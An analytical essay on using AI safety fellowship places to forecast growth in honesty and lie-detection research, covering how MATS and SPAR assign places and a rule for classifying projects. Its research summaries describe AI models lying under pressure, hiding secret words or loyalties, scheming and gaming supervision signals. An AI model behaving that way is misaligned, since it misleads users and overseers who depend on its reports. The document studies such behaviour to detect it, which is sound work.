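# Using AI safety fellowship places to forecast how many researchers will work on honesty and lie detection

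## What fellowship places are and why they might predict where researchers go

AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and fellowships are a common way into the field. A fellow, often new to the field, spends a few months on a project under an established researcher, usually hoping to publish the result. Programs announce their mentors and the topics those mentors want to work on, which gives an early indication of what new researchers are about to learn. One of these topics is honesty, which means getting AI models to say what they believe and detecting when they don't. A funder who wants to know whether honesty is gaining researchers relative to neighboring subjects might reasonably start by counting fellowship places.

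How much that count can tell the funder depends on what a place is, and on what becomes of the person who fills it.

### The programs

MATS, a nonprofit that works from Berkeley and London, runs a full-time program of 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows commit 40 hours a week, including at least an hour with their mentor, and usually also meet with a MATS research manager who helps them plan and get unstuck. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest program up to then. It also moved to three programs a year in 2026. The first autumn program ended on December 4, and the winter program starts on January 19, 2027. MATS will pay fellows in the winter cohort $6,400 a month and cover their housing, meals and travel, and technical projects can get up to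 $16,000 a month for computing.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time, and its projects typically take 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. Undergraduates and working professionals can apply, and many successful applicants have had no research experience. The nonprofit Kairos runs the program twice a year, with more than 400 fellows and 130 mentors per round, according to its 2026 job advertisement *SPAR Research Manager*. Mentors propose projects, and applicants apply to the ones they like. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* explains that teams present their results at an online Demo Day, and that many pairs continue working together afterward.

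Other programs work the same way. Since early 2025, the AI company Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows for four-month projects supervised by its own researchers. This autumn it was recruiting for a January cohort. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, ran a cohort in summer 2026.

Some people complete more than one of these fellowships. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a researcher who had already completed two other technical fellowships, one of them MATS. Adding up places across programs therefore overstates the number of newcomers, unless someone checks the names for repeats.

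The programs use different words for the same things, so a few definitions help. A *fellow* is anyone taking part, whether the program calls them a scholar, mentee or fellow. A *cohort* is the group that takes part in one round. A *stream* is one or more mentors with a research agenda, together with the fellows who work on it. A *track* is a broad grouping of streams, and MATS has seven: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. A *place* is one funded position for a fellow in a stream. It is better to count places than streams, since a stream can hold one fellow or many.

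### The four areas

Honesty work is research on making AI models say what they believe, detecting when they do not, or drawing out latent knowledge, which is information a model holds internally but does not report. Lie detection is the narrower task of classifying whether a model's statement contradicts what the model believes. *Aletheia's Quest*, a lie-detection competition held in the summer of 2026, similarly defined a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, where belief means knowledge the model shows consistently, including when nothing is pushing it to lie. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is therefore not lying.

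*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), is an example of an honesty project. They asked a model a factual question in a neutral setting and recorded the answer as its belief. Then they asked again under pressure, for instance after telling the model that it managed the public image of a family with a scandal to hide. They treated a contradictory second answer as a candidate lie, and a different model with access to the facts removed borderline cases. They then used many such examples to train models to answer the question "did you lie?" On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, training raised the detectors' score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but they reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Hopkins and Khullar did this work as fellows, and both list MATS and the Anthropic program as affiliations,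 so adding up the two programs' fellows would count them twice.

Evaluations test what models can do or tend to do. For example, an evaluation might check whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software, or whether it exploits the flaw without being asked. One project on SPAR's spring 2026 list aimed to greatly reduce the cost of safety tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

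Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers try to work out which parts of the network do what between the question and the answer. For example, fellows at Anthropic released a method for tracing some of the internal steps a model takes to produce a particular output.

AI control covers safety measures meant to work even if a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers in this area assume that a model may be untrustworthy and study how people could still use it safely.

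These areas overlap. A lie detector that reads a model's internal activity is honesty research that uses interpretability methods, and a test of how often models lie could equally count as honesty work or as an evaluation. Any comparison of the four areas needs a rule for classifying such projects.

### From places to the make-up of the field

The forecast relies on a chain of events in which programs assign places, fellows train in them, some of those fellows take research jobs, and their arrival changes the make-up of the field. Kairos makes a similar claim in its advertisement, which tells applicants that SPAR "shapes who becomes an AI safety researcher and what they work on." That line is recruiting copy and not evidence, but it states the hypothesis fairly. Each step assumes something that could be false.

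A count of places by subject assumes that fellows go on to do the work their stream's published description names. That assumption is safe for a stream with a single narrow agenda, but much less safe for the large Anthropic stream in MATS's *Autumn 2026* program, whose description ranges from AI control to model internals to model welfare. Researchers in that stream pitch projects after the program begins, and fellows get their assignments from the second week, so nobody could have learned the subjects of those places from the list beforehand. Narrower streams can also lead to work outside their main subject. Neel Nanda's stream at MATS is about interpretability, but its description allows for studying how to detect deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, was written by four MATS fellows and two senior researchers,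 including Nanda. It studies how to get truthful answers out of models from Chinese developers and how to detect the false ones, which is honesty work by any definition.

The training link relies on places being roughly equivalent, which may be about right within a program but is plainly wrong across programs. A MATS fellow who completes 12 weeks puts in about 480 hours, before any extension, while three months at SPAR takes somewhere between 65 and 260. A SPAR round of 400 has more than three times as many people as a MATS cohort of 120, but its total hours could be anywhere from less than half to nearly twice the MATS total. Neither way of counting is the correct one, so an analyst who pools the two programs has to choose and state a weighting. The weighting will change the answer if honesty projects make up a larger or smaller share of projects at SPAR than at MATS.

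The step from training to jobs brings in *persistence*, the chance that a fellow trained in an area still works in it later. Suppose area *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* places and persistence *q<sub>i</sub>*. It then gains about *n<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>* researchers from the cohort, and its share of all the researchers that the cohort supplies is

*n<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>j</sub> *n<sub>j</sub>q<sub>j</sub>*

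where the sum runs over all the areas. (The formula leaves out fellows who train in one area and switch to another, who would need a term of their own.) If persistence is the same everywhere, it cancels, and the share of places equals the share of new researchers. So the forecast can survive low persistence. What it cannot survive is *unequal* persistence. Say honesty has 10 places out of 100, and that 30% of its fellows stay in the area, against 60% elsewhere. Honesty then supplies 3 of 57 new researchers, about 5%, although it had 10% of the places. The alumni figures that programs publish do not settle the matter, since a number like the 75% of earlier alumni whom MATS counts as working in alignment, transparency and security lumps all the areas together.

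Misreading the last link would distort a forecast the most. The *entry share* of an area is the fraction of new researchers who go into it in a given period. The *stock share* is the fraction of all working researchers who are in it at one time. Fellowship places are evidence about the entry share, but people who ask how large a field is usually mean the stock share. In a made-up example, a field has 1,000 researchers and 50 of them work on honesty, so the stock share is 5%. Over a year, 200 people join and 20 of them work on honesty, so the entry share is 10%. If nobody leaves, the field now has 70 honesty researchers out of 1,200, or 5.8%. The stock share has risen by less than one percentage point, even though the entry share was twice as high. If 1,000 people had joined at the same entry share, doubling the field, the stock share would have risen to 7.5%. The faster a field grows, the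 sooner its stock share approaches its recent entry share.

Even for new researchers, fellowship places give only a partial picture, because some people enter the field by other routes. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which carried the call for mentors for SPAR's fall 2026 round, also listed doctoral positions in Tübingen and research jobs at institutes in London and Montreal. A forecast based only on fellowship places assumes either that few people take these other routes or that those who do divide among subjects in much the same way as fellows. The second assumption seems doubtful, since university departments and companies have their own reasons for choosing which subjects to staff.

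### Why anyone would want an early measure

Forecasting from fellowship places takes so many assumptions that it would hardly be worthwhile if a better measure were available as early. Headcounts (surveys of who works on what) and publications are more direct measures, but both tend to appear a year or more after people have chosen their subject. Fellowship places could serve as a *leading indicator*, a measure that changes before the quantity being forecast, as the number of building permits changes before the number of finished houses.

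The winter 2027 program at MATS shows how far ahead of a permanent job a fellow can choose a research stream. Applications closed on September 6, 2026, applicants who advanced chose their streams that month, and offers went out in November. The program runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, and extensions start about two weeks later. A fellow who takes one will finish between October 2027 and April 2028, 13 to 19 months after choosing a stream. A headcount of people in permanent jobs would miss the fellow until then, and a count of papers might not include them much sooner. If MATS keeps running three programs a year, it will have started three more cohorts by spring 2028, so a funder who waited for the headcount would be correcting decisions that MATS had already repeated several times. This gap is shorter for fellows who skip the extension, and shorter still at SPAR, where a round takes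 about five months from the opening of applications to the end of the research period.

None of these programs publishes the number the funder wants, which is how many places go to honesty work. MATS divides its tracks by method or broad field, so honesty work falls under Empirical along with most other experiments on models. SPAR's announcement of its spring 2026 round gave a project count for each area, but it grouped alignment, evaluations and control together and had no group for honesty. The research areas Anthropic lists for its fellows include interpretability and control, but not honesty. Honesty work could be separated from the rest. Shallow Review's *Lie and deception detectors*, part of a survey of AI safety research, gives such detectors their own category.

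Finer labels do not solve the problem either. The stated aims of Owain Evans's MATS stream, *Truthful AI*, include detecting deception and dishonesty in language models, but the subject labels beside Evans's name are "Misalignment Science" and "Capability and Propensity Evaluations", so sorting by label would put the stream under evaluations. One of the 137 projects that SPAR listed for spring 2026 is titled "Stress-testing honesty training", but its tags are AI control and alignment. To estimate the share of honesty work, someone therefore has to read each stream or project description and decide what the work is for.

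## How programs choose mentors and assign places

Researchers apply to MATS to be mentors, advisors rate them, and MATS decides how many fellows to offer each one. The mentors then choose their fellows, who often choose their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", and its description of the winter 2024-25 cohort includes figures for each stage, which show how much a count of places leaves out.

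### The winter 2024-25 cohort

For that cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors. MATS asked them about their experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of fellows they expected to take. Together they expected to take about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80, so it would have had to refuse most of these requests however strong the applicants were.

Twelve advisors reviewed the applications. MATS had listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Advisors could rate an applicant from 1 to 10, recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, state their confidence and declare any conflict of interest. Most concentrated on applicants in subjects they knew. The median applicant had four reviewers, and one who applied late had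 only one.

As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or higher. It also accepted some with ratings between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it thought its sample of advisors might be biased. For some neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. This could help a small subject such as honesty, but MATS did not say which areas it considered neglected.

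MATS based the number of fellows per mentor on the advisors' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from fellows and from its own research managers. It then accepted one very prominent researcher who came forward after it had expected to finalize the numbers. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so it gave more to others and added mentors from the waiting list. It ended up with 77 fellows.

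MATS then had five tracks, which were divided by subject more than its current tracks are. "Oversight" here means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, and "agency" covers theoretical work on how agents behave and interact.

| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
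| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |

(The applicants in the table add up to 86, one short of the total that MATS gives.)

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants, but MATS accepted only 29% of them, compared with 57% in evaluations and 61% in oversight and control. Its accepted mentors had about 2.6 fellows each, against 2.0 in the cohort as a whole, which partly offset the low acceptance rate. The last column alone does not show that interpretability was the largest subject among applicants.

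Six of the twelve advisors worked on interpretability, as many as worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so a shortage of interpretability experts does not explain the low acceptance rate. A likelier explanation is that MATS wanted less interpretability research. After the previous winter's program, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues announced in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS planned to introduce an advisory board and move away from "such a large interpretability dominance." The advisors may also have found the interpretability applicants weaker. MATS has not published average ratings by subject, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

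### The dispute over unnamed advisors

MATS did not at first name its advisors. A commenter on its account of the process objected that knowing how many advisors were interested in control, or had worked at a large AI company, gave readers little to judge them by. The commenter wanted more specific information or, ideally, names, so that somebody would be accountable for the choices. MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, and that anonymity protected honest ratings, as in academic peer review. It said the integrity of the process depended on MATS and its main funders, just as a journal's depends on its editors. The commenter answered that most peer review in the history of science was not anonymous, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be public. MATS later named ten of the twelve, and the other two asked not to be named.

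The objection was sound, and the names only partly answer it. They show, for example, that Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had both run MATS streams, helped to choose other mentors. MATS did not use advisors' ratings of themselves, but a conflict-of-interest rule cannot stop advisors from preferring their own kind of research, and that preference would distort a forecast. An outsider would need the ratings as well as the names to detect it.

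The panel also changes between cohorts, and MATS added at least five advisors for summer 2025. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said the panel had 20 to 40 people and was the primary influence on which tracks MATS selects. He said it had historically rated governance researchers relatively low, even though it included many of them. A change in the panel can therefore change a subject's share from one cohort to the next, even if the field stays the same.

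### Marginal value and funders

In winter 2023-24, before MATS had an advisory board, its executives chose the mentors. They could not fund all the fellows those mentors wanted, so they assigned places by marginal value, giving each place to the mentor with whom they thought one more fellow would do the most good, up to the limit each mentor had set. Rocket and colleagues explain that an experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one got any. But a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

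Under this rule, the number of places in a subject can depend heavily on one mentor. Nanda's interpretability stream had 10 of that winter's 63 fellows. If Nanda had not mentored that winter, interpretability places might have fallen sharply, and an analyst could have mistaken that for a loss of interest.

The executives also considered how a mentor would otherwise spend the time, and whether universities or existing hiring routes already supplied the mentor with people. They worried that cohorts of about 60 could unintentionally steer a field of only about 500 technical researchers. A program that holds back where other routes are strong will give few places to some subjects that are gaining many researchers, which makes it harder to forecast from places. Governance may be an example, since Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that MATS had never felt the need to give it extra weight because other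 organizations had always run bigger governance programs. An analyst would have to check whether something similar is true of honesty before treating a low count at MATS as a low count overall.

Funders affect both the size of a cohort and the choice of mentors. Rocket and colleagues write that the number of fellows depends on how much money MATS receives, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors. Kidd said in a 2023 online discussion that funders' preferences also partly shaped the mentor portfolio. He largely agreed with those preferences but wanted a wider range of funders so that MATS could support more speculative research.

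MATS has since become more dependent on one source. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, with $20.0 million (96%) from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the closely linked Good Ventures foundation. In 2024 Coefficient Giving's share was about 65%. These figures don't show that anyone asked for more or less of a particular subject, but if these funders lost interest in one, MATS would have little other money to pay for it.

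Small donors can still add places. Before the winter 2024-25 cohort, MATS reported that donations through the crowdfunding site Manifund had paid for about 11 more fellows. It estimated the cost of one more fellow in summer 2024 at $24,400. At that price, funding five more honesty fellows would have cost about $122,000, and the program would also have needed mentors willing to take them.

### Applicants and central review

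Until recently, prospective fellows applied to each stream separately. MATS still required at least one stream application for winter 2026. An unsigned analysis of selection data, apparently from inside MATS (2026), describes that cohort's review as partly centralized and the summer 2026 review as the first fully central one. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Language models graded their applications against set criteria, the streams ranked the applicants who got through, and about 120 received offers. MATS has kept central evaluation for winter 2027, and the final matching uses both mentors' rankings of applicants and applicants' rankings of streams.

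Central review changes which applicants a mentor sees, though it does not directly change how many places the mentor has. The summer 2026 score for the Empirical track gave mathematical skill a weight of only 7%. Yet according to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part of the same unsigned analysis, mathematical skill was the strongest predictor of whether an interpretability stream would rank an applicant. A common score could therefore screen out applicants whom one group of mentors would have wanted. If it screened out enough of them, a stream might leave places empty.

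However, applicants were plentiful in summer 2026. According to the analysis, 604 people applied to at least one of eight interpretability streams, 699 to at least one of eleven streams on dangerous-capability evaluations, and 627 to at least one of thirteen on control and oversight. (The same person could appear in all three groups, and the interpretability figure leaves out Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately.) In each group, the streams ranked fewer than one applicant in ten. When every subject has this many applicants to spare, demand from fellows has little effect on the number of places and mostly affects who fills them.

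Many fellows also join a stream other than their first choice. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 (37%) joined the stream they had ranked first and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. The others joined a stream they had ranked lower or not ranked, often because they had submitted no list. A fellow in an honesty stream may therefore have preferred interpretability, and might go back to it after the program.

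### Separating the influences

An allocation of places is thus a mixture of how many researchers offer to mentor, what advisors think of them, what funders will pay for and, to a smaller extent, what applicants want. Comparing mentor applications, accepted mentors and places separates some of this. For each subject,

*places* = *a* × *r* × *m*

where *a* is the number of people who applied to mentor, *r* is the fraction accepted, and *m* is the average number of fellows per accepted mentor.

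In winter 2024-25, MATS accepted 29% of the 24 would-be interpretability mentors and gave them an average of 2.57 fellows each, for about 18 places (24 × 0.29 × 2.57). Evaluations had about 17 places (14 × 0.57 × 2.13), with fewer would-be mentors but a higher acceptance rate. If MATS had accepted interpretability mentors at the evaluations rate and still given them 2.57 fellows each, interpretability would have had about 35 places, nearly half the cohort.

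The first factor, *a*, measures mentor supply, although some researchers may not apply if they expect to be rejected. The acceptance rate, *r*, mainly reflects the advisors' judgement and MATS's own wish for diversity. The number of fellows per mentor, *m*, is harder to interpret because it depends on the advisors' recommendations, the program's budget and the mentors' own limits. In the winter 2023-24 survey by Rocket and colleagues, 95% of mentors said that an additional fellow would have taken time from their own projects. MATS could clarify *m* by publishing how many fellows the mentor applicants in each subject requested.

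None of the three factors isolates the influence of funders. To isolate it, a forecaster would have to compare cohorts before and after a change in funding, or find out which streams gained places when a new donor appeared.

Honesty was not one of the five tracks, so the published figures do not allow this calculation for it. An analyst could ask MATS for the three numbers, which might change the forecast considerably. Suppose honesty has four places, under two mentors. If only those two people applied to mentor, a shortage of mentors is limiting the number of places, and more money would add few until more honesty researchers were willing to supervise. If twelve applied, ten did not get in. Some of those ten may be training new researchers elsewhere, in which case the four places understate how many people are entering honesty work.

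Recent MATS allocations reflect the selectors' judgement much more than early ones did. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022. For summer 2025 there were 115 applicants, and *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) lists 57 mentors, about half that number. For winter 2026 the acceptance rate was 27%. A rise in honesty's share between 2022 and 2026 could therefore mean that more researchers wanted to supervise the subject, or only that selectors preferred it to the alternatives.

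### Pooled streams

In some of the largest streams, places do not have a known subject, although everything above assumes that they do. In MATS's summer 2026 "megastream", mentors from several organizations shared one application. Applicants could name mentors they wanted to work with but did not commit to a project. At the start of the program, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations presented projects, and fellows could propose their own. Fellows had about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. Whoever had proposed a project became its main mentor.

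The autumn 2026 Anthropic stream worked in much the same way, with eleven mentors, all from Anthropic. Their interests, as MATS describes them, vary widely. Samuel Marks leads a team whose problems include detecting when language models are lying. Nicholas Carlini works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can attack machine learning systems, and Kyle Fish works on the welfare of AI models. A fellow who joined this stream could have ended up working with any of the eleven mentors.

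The safest approach is to keep these places separate and give a range, since it would be wrong to count all of them as honesty work because of Marks, and also wrong to count none. In an invented cohort of 100 places, with 8 in honesty streams and 20 in a pooled stream, honesty's share would be between 8% and 28%. The analyst can narrow the range once the projects are known, but the forecast will then give less advance notice.

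Most other streams are easier to classify, though they vary in how much choice fellows have over their projects. Applicants to a summer 2026 stream on cybersecurity benchmarks were told that the mentors would set the project's direction. In an agent-foundations stream on what would justify trusting an AI system, fellows could settle on a topic with their mentor by about the second week, but within a much narrower field than the megastream's. In autumn 2026, MATS listed a stream on monitoring AI agents for scheming (covertly working toward aims their developers did not intend), in which every fellow would work on the same project. The published description of a stream like this is almost as useful as a list of finished projects.

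### How SPAR differs

People apply to SPAR for specific projects that mentors have posted, rather than to a shared pool, so an analyst can see what the work is meant to be before the mentors have chosen anyone. This is not possible with the megastream. SPAR's *Advice for applying* explains that the mentor, not the SPAR team, decides whom to shortlist.

In fall 2025 the most popular SPAR project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. These numbers are an unreliable measure of which subjects newcomers want to enter, because SPAR notes that well-known mentors and prestigious organizations attract more applicants, whatever the subject. SPAR also marks projects with few applications to steer people toward them, and it encourages people to apply widely. Those who applied to between six and ten projects had a 33% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 13% for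 those who applied to one or two. Someone who takes a place on an honesty project may therefore have applied to nine others on different subjects.

SPAR's project list is therefore better evidence of what mentors want to supervise than of what fellows want to study. It probably also reflects the supply of willing mentors more closely than a recent MATS list does, although an analyst would need to know how many proposals SPAR had turned down. If honesty had a larger share of projects at SPAR than at MATS, one possible reason would be that many researchers were willing to supervise it but MATS's advisors approved few of them.

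## Deciding which projects count as honesty work

The programs' own labels do not identify honesty projects, so comparing honesty's share at SPAR with its share at MATS requires another way to recognize them. The largest MATS track, Empirical, covers most experimental work on models, whatever its aim. Its description mentions interpretability, AI control, evaluations, red-teaming, robustness, scalable oversight and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior), but not honesty.

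The labels beside mentors' names are more specific, but they change. MATS's *Samuel Marks* page labels Marks "Control", "Model Organisms", "Red-Teaming" and "Scheming and Deception". MATS's *Anthropic* page, which covers the pooled stream that Marks belongs to, labels Marks "Interpretability", "Misalignment Science" and "AI Control and Monitoring". Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, also has two sets of labels. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page includes "Red-Teaming" and another MATS page omits it, although both list the same three research interests in the same words. MATS seems to have replaced one set of labels with another. The labels without "Red-Teaming" are probably newer, since MATS's *Neel Nanda* page for winter 2027 uses them.

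"Scheming and Deception" was the MATS label closest to honesty, and the newer pages have nothing as close. MATS now gives the label "Misalignment Science" to ten of the eleven mentors in the Anthropic stream, including Kyle Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. Counting by label across the change could make deception research seem to disappear from MATS while the same people were still doing it.

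### A rule with three levels

An analyst who instead reads the descriptions needs a rule that someone else could apply with much the same result. The rule below has three levels. The coder (the person classifying the projects) asks the questions from the top and stops at the first yes.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Is the stated aim to make models say what they believe, to detect when they do not, or to draw out what they know but do not report? | Building a detector for a model's lies |
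| Middle | Does the project study deception or hidden beliefs, but with some other aim? | Finding out what kinds of training make a model deceptive |
| Broad | Does the description mention deception, honesty or hidden knowledge as something the work could help with? | Building a general tool for reading a model's internal activity, with deception as one possible use |

The counts are cumulative, so a hypothetical list with 5 strict, 10 middle and 20 broad projects has a strict count of 5, a middle count of 15 and a broad count of 35. All three are worth publishing because a funder who wants more lie detectors needs a different number from one who wants more people who understand deception.

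Asking what a project would produce if it succeeded helps separate strict from middle. A project is strict if it would produce a detector, a method for getting truthful answers, or information that the model was withholding. It is middle if it would produce an explanation of how deception arises or a new deceptive model for others to study. A test of how often models lie is also an evaluation, but it counts as strict because counting lies requires detecting them.

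The broad level should include only projects whose descriptions mention honesty or something close to it. Almost any study of a model's internals might someday help someone catch a lie, so without this requirement the broad count would depend mostly on which uses the coder could imagine.

### Lying and plain error

Many projects aim to make models say fewer false things, but most of them are not honesty work. The distinction comes from the definition of lying that *Aletheia's Quest* took from *Liars' Bench*, a set of tests for lie detectors by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025): "the assistant lies if it states something it believes to be false."

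*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) expresses a similar distinction in symbols. Let *B* be the model's belief, *S* its statement and *T* the truth. The model lies when *S* ≠ *B* and the statement is meant to convince someone. It is inaccurate when *B* ≠ *T*. The condition for lying does not include *T*, so a model can be wrong without lying. For example, a model lies if it consistently answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra but tells a user who insists on Sydney that the user is right. A model that has learned that the capital is Sydney, and says so, is mistaken but not lying. If this model said "Canberra" to please someone, it would be lying even though the statement is true.

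Ren and colleagues also measured both properties in 27 models. They gave each model a reason to say something false, then asked it neutral questions to find out what it believed. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60). Making models more knowledgeable therefore may not make them more honest, so a project to reduce factual errors should not count as honesty work, even if its description uses the word "truthful". Coders will see such descriptions because developers often treat tests of accuracy as tests of honesty.

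Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as a lie. Only some of the work that Shallow Review lists under lie detection requires an intent to deceive. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts an answer as a lie only if it is also wrong, which would exclude an attempted lie that happens to be true, like the accidental "Canberra". A coder does not need to settle these disagreements, because all of these definitions exclude sincere mistakes.

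*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, offers a useful test for doubtful cases. It defines a lie detection method as one that classifies whether a statement is a lie "for the model in question". A fact-checker should give the same verdict on a sentence whichever model wrote it, but a lie detector may have to give different verdicts, because one model may have learned that the sentence is false and another may not.

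The strict level, however, covers more than lying. A model can withhold information without saying anything false. Ren and colleagues deliberately left such omissions out of their benchmark, but research on latent knowledge deals with them, so a coder who looked only for lies would miss some projects that belong in the strict count.

### Applying the rule to MATS streams

The same labels recur across streams that the rule puts at different levels.

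| Stream | Labels MATS gives its mentors | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI (Owain Evans and Jan Betley) | Misalignment Science; Capability and Propensity Evaluations | Strict for part of the stream |
| Anthropic (Samuel Marks and ten others) | Eight labels, none of them about honesty | Undecided until fellows choose projects; Marks's own agenda is middle |
| Neel Nanda | Interpretability; AI Control and Monitoring | Broad |
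| Science of Scheming (Apollo Research) | Misalignment Science; AI Control and Monitoring; Capability and Propensity Evaluations | Middle |
| Secret loyalties (Alfie Lamerton and Joe Kwon) | Policy and Governance; Technical AI Governance; Misalignment Science; Structural Risk and Societal Dynamics | Middle |

Evans's stream is the only one of the five with honesty work among its headline aims. Its other headline aim is evaluating dangerous capabilities. The detection work meets the strict definition of honesty work, but it is one of five topics in MATS's fuller description. The other four are models' awareness of their own situation, predicting when dangerous capabilities will emerge, reasoning that emerges during training, and using language models to improve human judgement. A fellow could spend the whole program on any of these four without doing honesty work.

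Marks leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which wants to supervise AI systems by checking whether the thinking behind their behavior is suspicious, as well as whether the behavior looks good. That description puts the agenda at the middle level, because it is about what models conceal and lie detection is only one of several problems. MATS's *Sam Marks* page describes the same team's work as "related to honesty, alignment auditing, and improving oversight", and a coder who read only that sentence might well choose strict. Neither description is enough to classify the Anthropic stream as a whole. The six areas in the stream's overview do not include honesty, although one is building models that are deceptively aligned, meaning that they pretend to have the values their developers wanted.

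The description of Nanda's stream also mentions detecting deception, but as one of several possible projects in applied interpretability. Others include working out why a model did something worrying and stopping models from realizing that someone is testing them. This puts the stream at the broad level. On another page, MATS gives Nanda the single label "Interpretability", which fits the stream as described.

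The autumn 2026 stream on the science of scheming is about deception but does not aim to produce a detector. According to MATS's *Apollo Research* page, one project would measure how much "handholding" a model needs before it becomes deceptively aligned, and whether more capable models need less. Another would investigate why models come to think about what will earn them reward and then pursue it. This project is a weaker case for honesty work, because a model can pursue reward openly. MATS's *Apollo Research Science of Scheming* page describes the stream somewhat differently, with more about how models game the signals that developers use to supervise them. The stream as a whole belongs in the middle category under either description, but an analyst should save a dated copy of the text because it may change.

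*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a model with a secret loyalty as one that advances the interests of a particular person or organization without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. According to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* page, fellows can build such models or test how well audits and other methods detect and remove secret loyalties. Concealment is central to both kinds of project, so the stream is middle. It is not strict as a whole, because a model might conceal its loyalty without saying anything it believes to be false. A project that got such a model to admit whom it worked for would be strict. Most of the mentors' labels concern governance, so a search for technical work on deception could easily miss the stream.

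The middle level matters to the forecast because researchers need models that lie in order to test a lie detector, and the fellows in these two streams would be learning how to make them. A forecaster can't tell from a stream's description whether its fellows will later move into honesty work.

### Honesty papers from streams with other labels

Descriptions can also put a stream too low, as several papers by MATS fellows show.

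The oldest is *How to Catch an AI Liar*, from 2023. MATS lists three of the paper's eight authors, Pacchiardi, Chan and Ilan Moscovitz, as fellows, and Evans was a senior author. The team instructed GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model, to lie in answer to factual questions. After each answer they asked a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie, and fed the replies into a simple statistical classifier. They trained and tested it on data from 1,280 lies and 1,280 truthful answers.

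The detector scored above 0.99 on subjects it had not seen in training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.76 on lies told in role-played situations, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, and 0.42 when the model was agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, although a modified version reached 0.74. Pacchiardi and colleagues also replaced the correct answers of truthful models with wrong ones, and the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It was responding to something other than plain error, so this was honesty research by any of the definitions above. It would be classed as evaluations under Evans's current labels.

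In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that withhold information. They trained 20 versions of a small Google model to play a game like Taboo, in which each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The word was also absent from the training data, so the model had to infer it. The models never revealed the word when asked directly. The team then used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity partway through processing into predictions of the next word. For 75% of the models, the secret word was among the top five predictions in at least one of ten attempts. Showing the hints to another language model worked better, identifying the word for 95% of the models with one guess per attempt, but Cywiński and colleagues doubted that this would work on a model concealing a more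 complex objective.

Cywiński and Ryd did this project as MATS fellows, with Nanda as a co-author. It aimed to draw out latent knowledge, which fits a strict definition of honesty work, and interpretability was one of its methods. Cywiński and Ryd continued the work with others in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which used three families of secret-keeping models. Conmy and Marks were that paper's joint main advisors, so an analyst who sorted by mentor could file it under interpretability or control, depending on which advisor's labels came first.

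A project can change category as it develops. Casademunt and colleagues' paper on censored Chinese models is about honesty throughout, but two of the fellows first suggested the project as a test of interpretability techniques on those models. A coder who had seen only that suggestion would have recorded it as interpretability, and as honesty only at the broad level, if at all.

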